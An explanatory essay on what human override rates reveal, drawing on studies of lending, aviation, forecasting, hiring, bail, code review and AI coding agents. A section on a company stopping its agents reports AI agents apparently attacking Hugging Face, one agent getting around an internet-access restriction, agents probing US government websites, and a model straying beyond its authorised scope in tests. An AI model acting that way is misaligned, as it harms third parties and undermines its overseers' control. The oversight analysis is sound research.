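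Wu and colleagues' results also bear on Anthropic's reading that experienced users swap one kind of supervision for another. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely when the agent did ask for approval, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If they were swapping one kind of supervision for another, they might be expected to take more care elsewhere. They could also have compensated by interrupting more often, but the comparison didn't cover that. Some 57% of all respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed, usually because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

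Yan ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left those decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

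The group with rules did worst. The share of unrequested actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Since 35 people in that group faced seven such actions each, they blocked about 40%. That means the people who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60%, and the automated reviewer about 54%. In this experiment people did at least as well as the machine, whereas in Anthropic's they did far worse. The tasks were very different, as Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, more than a third of them objectionable, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones. Real use of a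 coding agent looks more like the testers' task. Even so, people who only had to judge 18 actions let through about 40% of the unrequested ones.

### Code review when output doubles

Code review gives people another chance to stop an agent's work. A developer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer approves the changes in advance, and people can still reverse them after the merge with a "revert".

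In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

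The share of pull requests that were merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. On those two figures, twice the output had cost nothing in quality. The review records look different:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
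| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company's pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each person was therefore spreading about the same attention over far more code, and the total amount of reviewing had not fallen.

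Flat merge and revert rates can't show whether reviewers were still checking the code. The merge rate stays high if reviewers approve everything without reading it. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people may notice when fewer read the code. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but the revert rate didn't rise because all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues add that neither rate measures service failures, defects that nobody reverts or code that becomes harder to maintain.

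It would be just as hasty to conclude that reviewers had stopped caring. The AI-written code may have been good, and the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers who had stopped caring wouldn't produce that pattern. Settling the question would require knowing how many faulty changes reviewers saw and approved, which merge and revert counts don't measure.

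That evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, and human review didn't decline as much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

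### When a company stops its own agents

A user who interrupts an agent stops one task, but the company that runs the agents can stop all the agents if it knows it needs to.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed this on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had authority over its agents throughout, but it didn't know there was a decision to make, like the pilots with ice on one wing.

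OpenAI's later interventions were much larger. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, states that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September, and by 25 September it said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, however, tied that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that hadn't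 reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A handful of stops is an override rate of practically zero, given the number of actions the agents took. But each stop halted whole training programmes or held back a product, which is much more disruptive than a user refusing a prompt. None of the stops could undo the July attack. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the company itself to judge when it has met that condition.

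## What an override rate shows and what it hides

The main figures for lending, aviation, trading and AI agents differ both in the event counted and in the denominator:

| Field | Event counted | Divided by | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Final decision differs from the software's recommendation | Mortgage applications | 9% | 2018–2019 | Bhutta and colleagues |
| Aviation | Flight departs from the plan the crew first entered | Flights | About 90% | Published 2013 | PARC/CAST |
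| Aviation | Time with the autopilot off | Flights, averaging 72 minutes in the air | Under 7 min 20 s on 95% of flights | One year, published 2018 | Barry |
| Aviation | Aircraft moves the opposite way to a collision advisory | Advisories | 34% | 12 months | Eurocontrol |
| Trading | Trader changes the maximum size in one quoting system | Nothing (a raw count) | About 985 changes | January 2020–February 2021 | PRA |
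| AI agents | User refuses a permission prompt | Prompts shown | 7%, later 3% | Published 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI agents | User interrupts the agent | Turns | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced users) | Late 2025–early 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI agents | Anthropic employee intervenes | Sessions | 5.4 per session, falling to 3.3 | August–December 2025 | Anthropic |

Ranking these figures would be meaningless. None of the three aviation figures isolates cases where a pilot overruled a system because it was wrong. Time is also a poor measure of importance, because a pilot who practises an approach by hand adds more to the total than one who takes over for ten seconds to stop a dangerous descent. An autopilot corrects the controls continuously, so nobody can convert minutes of hand-flying into a share of its decisions.

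A mortgage application ends in one decision, so the lender can depart from the recommendation only once. Work with an AI agent has no single decision to count, so the override rate depends on the unit chosen. Suppose a programmer's only session of the day has ten turns, in which the agent takes 200 actions and asks permission for 40 of them. She refuses one prompt and interrupts one turn. She has refused 2.5% of prompts and interrupted 10% of turns. Her two interventions equal 1% of the agent's actions, and she has intervened in 100% of her sessions that day.

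An override rate also leaves out any case not counted in its denominator. Someone who has switched off nearly all of an AI agent's permission prompts could refuse half of the remaining ones and still control very little of what the agent does.

### Four explanations for a low rate

Managers who count overrides the same way every month can at least compare one month with the next. They still have to work out why the rate is low. There are four main explanations, and a different observation would support each:

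| Explanation | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| The machine is right | An independent check of accepted decisions finds few errors, even with no limits screening the machine's output |
| The person does not notice errors | The check finds errors, and the person had no doubts about those cases at the time |
| The person notices and does not act | The check finds errors, and the person did have doubts about those cases |
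| People exercise control earlier, through limits and design | Few errors reach the person, but many more do when somebody loosens the limits |

Anthropic has some evidence that its staff intervene less because Claude Code needs less correction. Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so it may have counted some as successes despite errors that users missed. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions.

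A reliable machine also makes it more likely that the person will miss its errors. Research published by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, found that crews had more difficulty monitoring automation because it was so reliable. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand cases gets little practice at spotting errors. The reviewer can therefore miss nearly all of the machine's errors, and a small check may not reveal this. If one accepted decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain no errors about 60% of the time.

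Someone has to find out what a person thought at the time to tell whether they missed an error or saw it and kept quiet. A bank could ask underwriters to write down their view of an application before they see the score. Asking them afterwards works less well, because people who know how a case turned out may persuade themselves they had doubts.

Pilots have at least one reason not to override the autopilot. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article in the aviation-training trade press, reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in flight data monitoring, which searches recorder data for safety problems. Barry notes that airlines must run such a programme if they fly aircraft about the size of a Bombardier Q400 turboprop or larger. Halldale's evidence is about flying by hand for practice, but a pilot who took over to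 correct an autopilot mistake could set off the same alerts.

Lenders may have felt a similar pressure from the 10% rule of thumb. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a website for bankers, repeats a rumour that examiners would look for possible discrimination at banks with override rates above that level. A bank that believed this and had a 9% rate had a reason to discourage further overrides, even justified ones.

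Rules can also keep the rate low by removing the individual's choice. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, tells pilots they have to use automated systems in some circumstances, such as high workload, congested airspace and procedures that require the autopilot for precision. Some of the low hand-flying time therefore results from decisions by regulators and airlines, and that part is not evidence of whether pilots are willing to take over.

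Evidence that safeguards exist is weaker than evidence that they stop something. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement, but the estimate doesn't cover how many actions those safeguards blocked. At Citigroup, by contrast, the regulators found that hard blocks had cancelled more than half the value of the mistaken basket before the algorithm started selling.

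A low override rate can have more than one explanation in the same office. An underwriter may be right to accept the score on routine applications and still miss its errors on unusual ones.

### Catch rate and override accuracy

Two other measures describe how good the overrides are. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person corrects, and override accuracy is the share of the person's overrides that were right:

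Catch rate = machine errors corrected ÷ all machine errors

Override accuracy = correct overrides ÷ all overrides

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check all 10,000 and override 100. Ana is right in 90 of her overrides and Ben in 10 of his.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Override accuracy | 90% | 10% |
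| Catch rate | 45% | 5% |
| Machine errors left in place | 110 | 190 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 10 | 90 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 120 | 280 |

Ana reduces the number of errors from 200 to 120. Ben increases it to 280, so the firm would do better without his overrides. He found ten errors in 100 overrides, while 100 decisions picked at random would contain two on average. He is five times better than chance at spotting errors, but he still does harm because errors are so rare that most of the decisions he overrides are correct.

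This comparison treats every error as equally harmful. If leaving a machine error in place does more than nine times as much harm as reversing a correct decision, Ben's ten corrections outweigh his 90 mistakes. A trader who can disconnect a router may be in that position, since stopping a working router for a few minutes might cost far less than letting a faulty one run.

The measures are related:

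Catch rate = override rate × override accuracy ÷ machine error rate

For Ana, the catch rate is 1% × 90% ÷ 2% = 45%. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and people override 1%, they can't catch more than a fifth of its errors, however good their judgement is. A low override rate therefore guarantees a low catch rate when the machine's error rate is much higher. When the error rate is unknown or lower than the override rate, the override rate alone doesn't usefully limit the catch rate.

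Catch rates and override rates are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command, which is a catch rate because that command was always an error. In ordinary work, users refuse 3% of prompts. This is an override rate, and nobody knows how many of the other 97% they should have refused.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both measures require knowing the right answer in each case. In lending, the decision itself determines whether the bank ever learns it:

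| Score | Underwriter | What the bank later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approves | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Declines | Nothing |
| Decline | Approves | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Decline | Declines | Nothing |

A bank can therefore calculate the accuracy of its low-side overrides, where it lent to someone the score rejected, but not of its high-side overrides, where it turned down someone the score approved. It also can't calculate what share of the score's errors its underwriters caught, whether the score approved people who wouldn't repay or rejected people who would. It can count the bad loans that underwriters let through and the good borrowers they accepted despite the score, but not the bad loans they prevented or the good borrowers they also turned away.

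The gap affects most overrides in the mortgage data, because roughly 72% of them were refusals, which left no repayment record. Suppose a lender made 100 overrides, 72 refusals and 28 approvals, and 20 of the 28 approved borrowers repaid. Its override accuracy would be 20% if everyone it refused would have repaid, and 92% if none of them would have. The lender can't tell from its records where in that range the true figure lies.

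When a decision determines which outcomes can be observed, computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where people are screened in or out. Similarly, when a pilot disconnects an autopilot, nobody sees where it would have taken the aircraft.

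Incident records can also leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 52 real cases on which Anthropic tested auto mode came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. A catch rate measured on these cases covers only the errors that people can find.

Overrides make the lending problem worse, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain. Let *X* be the facts about the applicant that the lender recorded, let *y* show whether she would default, and let *a* show whether the bank observes the outcome because it approved her. Statisticians distinguish two situations:

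Missing at random: P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*)

Missing not at random: P(*a* | *X*, *y*) ≠ P(*a* | *X*)

In the "missing at random" case, approval depends only on the recorded facts, so approved and declined applicants with the same facts are equally likely to repay. This is true of a lender that always follows the same scorecard. But suppose underwriters turn down people with a County Court Judgment, a court order to pay a debt, and the judgment isn't among the recorded facts. The approved applicants are then probably safer than declined applicants with the same recorded facts. The private information that can make an override worthwhile therefore also makes it hard to evaluate. Kozodoi and colleagues add that in practice it is difficult to know which case applies, because the data don't include the missing factors.

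### What the remedies assume

Researchers have several ways of filling the gap, and each depends on something that the records can't confirm:

| Remedy | Method | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble declined ones | The lender used only recorded facts and approved some applicants of every kind |
| Inferred outcomes | Predict how declined applicants would have behaved from a model of the approved ones | People with the same recorded facts behave alike, or the analyst knows how much riskier the declined ones are |
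| Selection model | Estimate the approval decision and repayment together | The unexplained parts of both follow a normal distribution |
| Expert agreement | Use the experts' judgement in cases where they consistently agree | Experts who agree are right |
| Contraction | Compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones | Cases reach decision-makers at random, and some are lenient enough to reveal most outcomes |
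| Random approval | Lend to a random sample whatever their score | The lender really does choose at random and will bear the extra losses |

With reweighting, if people with short credit histories make up 20% of applicants but only 5% of approved borrowers, each approved one counts four times. But if the lender declined all of them, there are no approved borrowers to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the experts used no unrecorded information.

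They propose filling part of the gap with cases on which experts are consistent. That can help to train a model, but it is circular as a test of overrides because it measures the experts' judgement against itself.

Contraction is a method from research on bail that requires judges to receive cases at random. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know. They have an algorithm choose which of these defendants to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare its results with that judge's. A bank could do the same only if it assigned applications to underwriters at random.

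Random approval needs the fewest assumptions, but few researchers have had such data. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained it from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random. Tests run only on previously accepted customers gave misleading results. Guessing how declined applicants would have behaved improved the scorecards only modestly. Evaluating the scorecards better was more promising, and they estimated a profit gain of about 8% from using their evaluation method to decide what share of applicants to approve. The method simulates the missing outcomes many times using prior knowledge of how declined applicants tend to behave, so its accuracy depends on that knowledge.

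A random sample of all applicants mainly tests the scorecard. To measure the accuracy of high-side overrides directly, a bank would have to lend to a random few of the people its underwriters had refused. Such data may be rare because the bank would be spending money to check its own staff's judgment.

The remaining option is to report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies whether algorithms could improve on human decisions, can give only a range when the human saw information that the data lack. To get a single estimate, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The first assumption is hard to accept when the reviewer's job is to use information the machine doesn't have.

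### Frequent overrides without much benefit

A high override rate is ambiguous too. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, none of which implies that the agent had made a mistake.

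Sales forecasting provides better evidence, because a company learns how much it sold, whatever it had forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast demand for every product. Planners then reviewed the forecasts, usually in a meeting with marketing, sales and production staff, and changed those they thought were wrong.

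Forecasters changed from 8% of forecasts for one group of the retailer's products to 92% at the food manufacturer. The pooled rate was 19%, because the retailer's weekly forecasts made up 84% of the total. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article about the same companies, puts the average at 75%, which probably describes the three manufacturers. Even the retailer's low rate involved a lot of work. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so changing 8% meant about 520 changes each.

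Outside the retailer, Fildes and Goodwin found that adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because planners made them only when they had good information. Small adjustments made no material difference, and Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reported in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate.

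Many adjustments went in the wrong direction. If the software forecasts sales of 600, a planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the change has made the forecast worse. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at their median size. Manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 55% of the smaller upward adjustments and 74% of the larger ones. The retailer's forecasters did so for 36% and 61%, respectively.

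Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some planners made tiny changes to forecasts to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, then tired and accepted more of the later ones unchanged. If so, whether a planner overrode the software depended partly on a product's place on the agenda.

The planners also left some very bad forecasts alone. At the manufacturers, the forecasts that nobody adjusted were off by 60.5% on average, and repeating the previous month's sales would have reduced that to 37.5%. The software's median error was lower, however, at 13.6% compared with 22.2% for repeating the previous month's sales. Most of the untouched forecasts were therefore reasonable, but a minority were badly wrong, and the planners missed them despite adjusting about 70% of all forecasts.

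At the retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, an amount deliberately set above likely sales. A sensible adjustment therefore looks like a mistake when it is measured against sales. The accuracy of an override means little unless one knows what the person was trying to achieve, and the retailer had never defined that. Recorded reasons would have helped, but none of the four companies collected them effectively, although 69% of companies in a separate survey claimed to do so.

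At the manufacturers, the planners' downward adjustments were much more useful than their upward ones, which tended to be too optimistic. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if these companies had banned upward adjustments, the planners' remaining adjustments would have reduced error by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. In the working paper's data, that ban would have cut the override rate from about 70% to about 32%.

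## Whether human overrides improve the result

A firm that finds its staff's overrides unprofitable has reason to discourage them. Without removing the right to override, it can require a second signature, cap the override rate or give reviewers less time per case. The finding that sales planners' upward adjustments made forecasts worse is the kind that prompts managers to do this. Before acting on such a finding, a firm needs to know whether the study measured overrides at all.

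Studies that compare a person working alone with a machine working alone help a firm decide whether to replace the person. To decide whether the person should be able to overrule the machine, the firm needs to compare the machine's recommendations with the final decisions of someone who saw them and could change them.

### A machine against underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared automated underwriting with people who underwrote loans themselves. A large US car lender introduced the automated system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. Each application went at random to one or the other, so neither got the easier customers. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans.

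The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than human-underwritten loans and defaulted 6.8% less often, both in relative terms. In a conference presentation of the same experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that profit was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% on human-underwritten loans, and that the default rate was 1.6 points lower. The machine also charged 0.44 points more interest, so some of the extra profit probably came from higher rates rather than better judgement of risk.

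The people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, their results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This weakens the case for the common arrangement in which software handles routine cases and passes the hard ones to a person.

The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate on them. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders for the dealers' customers, so they had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under the limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. After three years, the machine's loans just under the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

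The experiment compared the machine with these underwriters deciding by themselves, and the machine did better. It didn't test what happens when an underwriter sees the machine's answer and changes it in the few cases where she has information the machine lacks. She might make more mistakes than the machine overall and still be right in those cases. The 10.2% is therefore a reason to consider automating the work, but weak evidence for restricting overrides.

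### Giving lenders a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing overrides. They worked with Credit2B, which scores the creditworthiness of businesses for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its neural network gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe.

At the end of November 2018, Credit2B added a slider to the screens of a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers. The slider was set to the recommended credit line, and suppliers could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw no change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

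The control group also had some discretion, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Before the experiment, lending differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, although for a quarter of the loans it hardly differed. Some suppliers required staff to follow the recommendation strictly, and others let them depart from it with a manager's approval. The software didn't save the slider's movements, so nobody knows how often people used it. Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent, and the gap between lending and recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider.

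Those suppliers lent no more in total than the others, but they made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved money towards customers with lower scores. Late payment still fell 13% more among them than in the control group, and fewer of their loans were likely to end up with a debt collector.

All of the benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which there was little public information. For listed companies and private firms with accounts, people with the slider did no better than people without it, apparently because the machine's output already reflected the public information.

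Discretion made credit quality worse for customers with many competing suppliers. That may have been deliberate, since a supplier can accept more risk to win business. Orders at suppliers with the slider rose 68% more than in the control group. The effect is surprisingly large for such a short period, and the order data came mainly from contact with the borrowers and their projections, so the figure is only suggestive.

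The experiment is good evidence that discretion can help, but it covers only two months of outcomes and measures late payment, not profit. Costello and colleagues also didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Officers who see the advice first

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed the loans that a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI decided every application by itself. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI rejected so many applications that the lender's growth suffered. The lender hired loan officers to make the final decision after reading the AI's recommendation.

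A loan officer receives the AI's report, which recommends approval or refusal. Even when it recommends refusal, the report gives an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. This isn't an override rate, because the data leave out every application that the officers declined. The figure also reflects their job, since the company hired them to approve more loans. Officers lent more than the AI advised (about 162,000 yuan on average, against 127,000), at lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17).

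For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculated:

Officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

On average, the officers slightly reduced profit (−0.5%). The median was close to zero (0.02%), and in 52% of cases the officer did better than the AI's terms would have. A few large losses pulled the average down.

The estimate of the AI's profit needs care because nobody can observe what would have happened on the AI's terms. The researchers took each borrower's actual repayments and scaled them to the amount the AI had recommended, even where it had recommended refusal. Suppose the AI advises refusing an applicant but names 120,000 yuan as the amount if the loan goes ahead, and the officer lends 160,000, ignoring the difference in interest rates. If the borrower defaults and the company loses half the money, the officer's loss is 80,000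 yuan. The calculation assigns the AI a loss of 60,000, although following its advice would have lost nothing. If the loan instead earns 16,000, the calculation credits the AI with 12,000, although a refusal would have earned nothing.

The method therefore understates both the harm and the benefit of overriding a refusal. It mostly measures whether officers chose better terms, and loan size accounted for 89% of the variation that the loan terms and overrides could explain. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using the company's average interest rate for loans that the AI would have refused, since the money would have gone to other borrowers. Their conclusions about when officers help held up, but the test still used the AI's recommended loan amount. The −0.5% should not be read as the loss from letting officers overrule the AI.

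The study is more informative about when officers do well. The officers wrote comments explaining their decisions, and the researchers searched these for information that the AI didn't have. One officer noted: "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." The table shows how the officers' contribution differed in various circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent:

| Circumstance | Difference in contribution |
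|---|---|
| Comment mentions that the borrower's family will help | +0.9 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.1 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in the number of loans approved | −0.7 |
| Approved in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.4 |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
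| Approved in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |

These are correlations, and a borrower whose children offer to help with the interest may be safer in other ways too. But the method compares two sets of terms for the same borrower, which reduces this problem.

How a firm asks its staff to use the AI's advice may also affect the result. In the field experiment *The Power of Disagreement*, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

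### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Outside lending, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they preferred.

The researchers called it an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one and left a yellow or green one unhired. For each group of applicants they calculated:

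Exception rate = exceptions made ÷ the most exceptions that were possible

If a manager fills two jobs from five green and five yellow applicants by hiring one of each, the manager has passed over four greens for one yellow, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is ten, from hiring two yellows, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate across about 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

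A high rate could mean that a manager knows a lot or that he is biased, and Hoffman and colleagues built a model to separate the two. The manager's satisfaction with a worker is:

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, and *k* is the weight he gives it. The manager can't see *a* directly but gets a hint of it from the interview. He makes more exceptions if his hints are accurate or if *k* is large. These two causes can be distinguished only by the quality of the hires. If managers made exceptions purely because they knew more, those who made more exceptions would hire better workers.

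Managers who overrode a hiring test more often made worse hires, judged by how long people stayed. Length of stay matters to these firms because their typical worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which may be paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. But among managers at the same location, those who overrode it at a rate one standard deviation above average hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter.

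The green applicants whom these managers passed over may have been unusually weak, so the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red hire, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

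The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined an offer appears to have overruled the test. The result still held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. It is a tendency among managers, so not every exception was necessarily a mistake.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

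In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked the same question about bail. Judges in one US city received an algorithm's recommendation about each defendant and could depart from it. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Because some outcomes are missing, which is known as the selective labels problem, the researchers developed methods for measuring accuracy without them.

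"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

If the court banned overrides, it would prevent the harm done by most judges but lose the contribution of the best ones. Letting only the good judges override would work better, but the court would have to identify them, and short records are misleading. Suppose 100 reviewers each make 20 overrides, and each override has a 50% chance of being right. About 13 reviewers will be right at least 13 times by chance and will look skilled. A bank with a handful of underwriters, each making a few dozen overrides a year, could easily promote the lucky ones.

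### Evidence from many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

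Combining people with AI improved results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at spotting the AI's mistakes. This is a problem for firms that rely on human override, because they usually bring in a machine for tasks it does better than their staff.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is a strict test, and the combination did beat people working alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so their AI systems are much weaker than current ones. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person, so better systems could make this more common in decision tasks, unless people also get better at choosing when to intervene.

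### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Private information is the best-supported explanation for why overrides help. Costello and colleagues found a benefit only for customers with little public information, and the Chinese loan officers did better when the meeting gave them information the AI didn't have. Overrides can therefore become less valuable as machines use more data. A diligent supplier might once have checked a customer's social media accounts by hand, but by 2018 human judgement already added nothing for customers who had them.

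Incentives can cancel the benefit. The car lender's underwriters wanted to win deals. The Chinese company put a large screen in the officers' meeting room showing in real time how many loans each had approved. In July 2024 the company began giving the default rate of officers' recent loans the same weight in their evaluations as the number approved. After that, information from the meetings added more to profit, and the harm from a shared home town and from Friday afternoons was no longer statistically detectable. But tiredness and complicated applications did more harm than before, perhaps because the officers were trying harder. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of one year, so something else may have changed as well.

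Pressure doesn't reliably improve decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Although the judges overrode the algorithm less often, defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

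It is plausible that feedback improves overrides, but the evidence is less direct. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they had hired, so they had little chance to learn which exceptions had been mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving such managers more information about how their hires turn out, or tying their pay to it. They also found that the benefit of the test grew over time, which suggests that managers learned to use it. None of these studies tested the effect of changing feedback alone.

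### Rare, very costly errors

Most of these studies report an average over ordinary cases, which can miss the rare, large losses that overrides are meant to prevent. Suppose that unnecessary interventions cost a firm $500,000 a year, and that once in 20 years an intervention prevents a loss of $100 million. In the long run the power to intervene is worth $5 million a year, ten times what it costs. But a two-year study has only about a 10% chance of including such an event, so about nine in ten such studies would find that overrides lose money.

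In *When Models Fail*, which has not yet appeared in a journal, Khoei (2025) examined how automated underwriting of car loans performed when COVID-19 arrived. Lenders automate more of their decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared borrowers just above those thresholds with similar borrowers just below them. Default rates did not differ significantly before the pandemic, but after it began, automated loans defaulted more often than loans underwritten by people.

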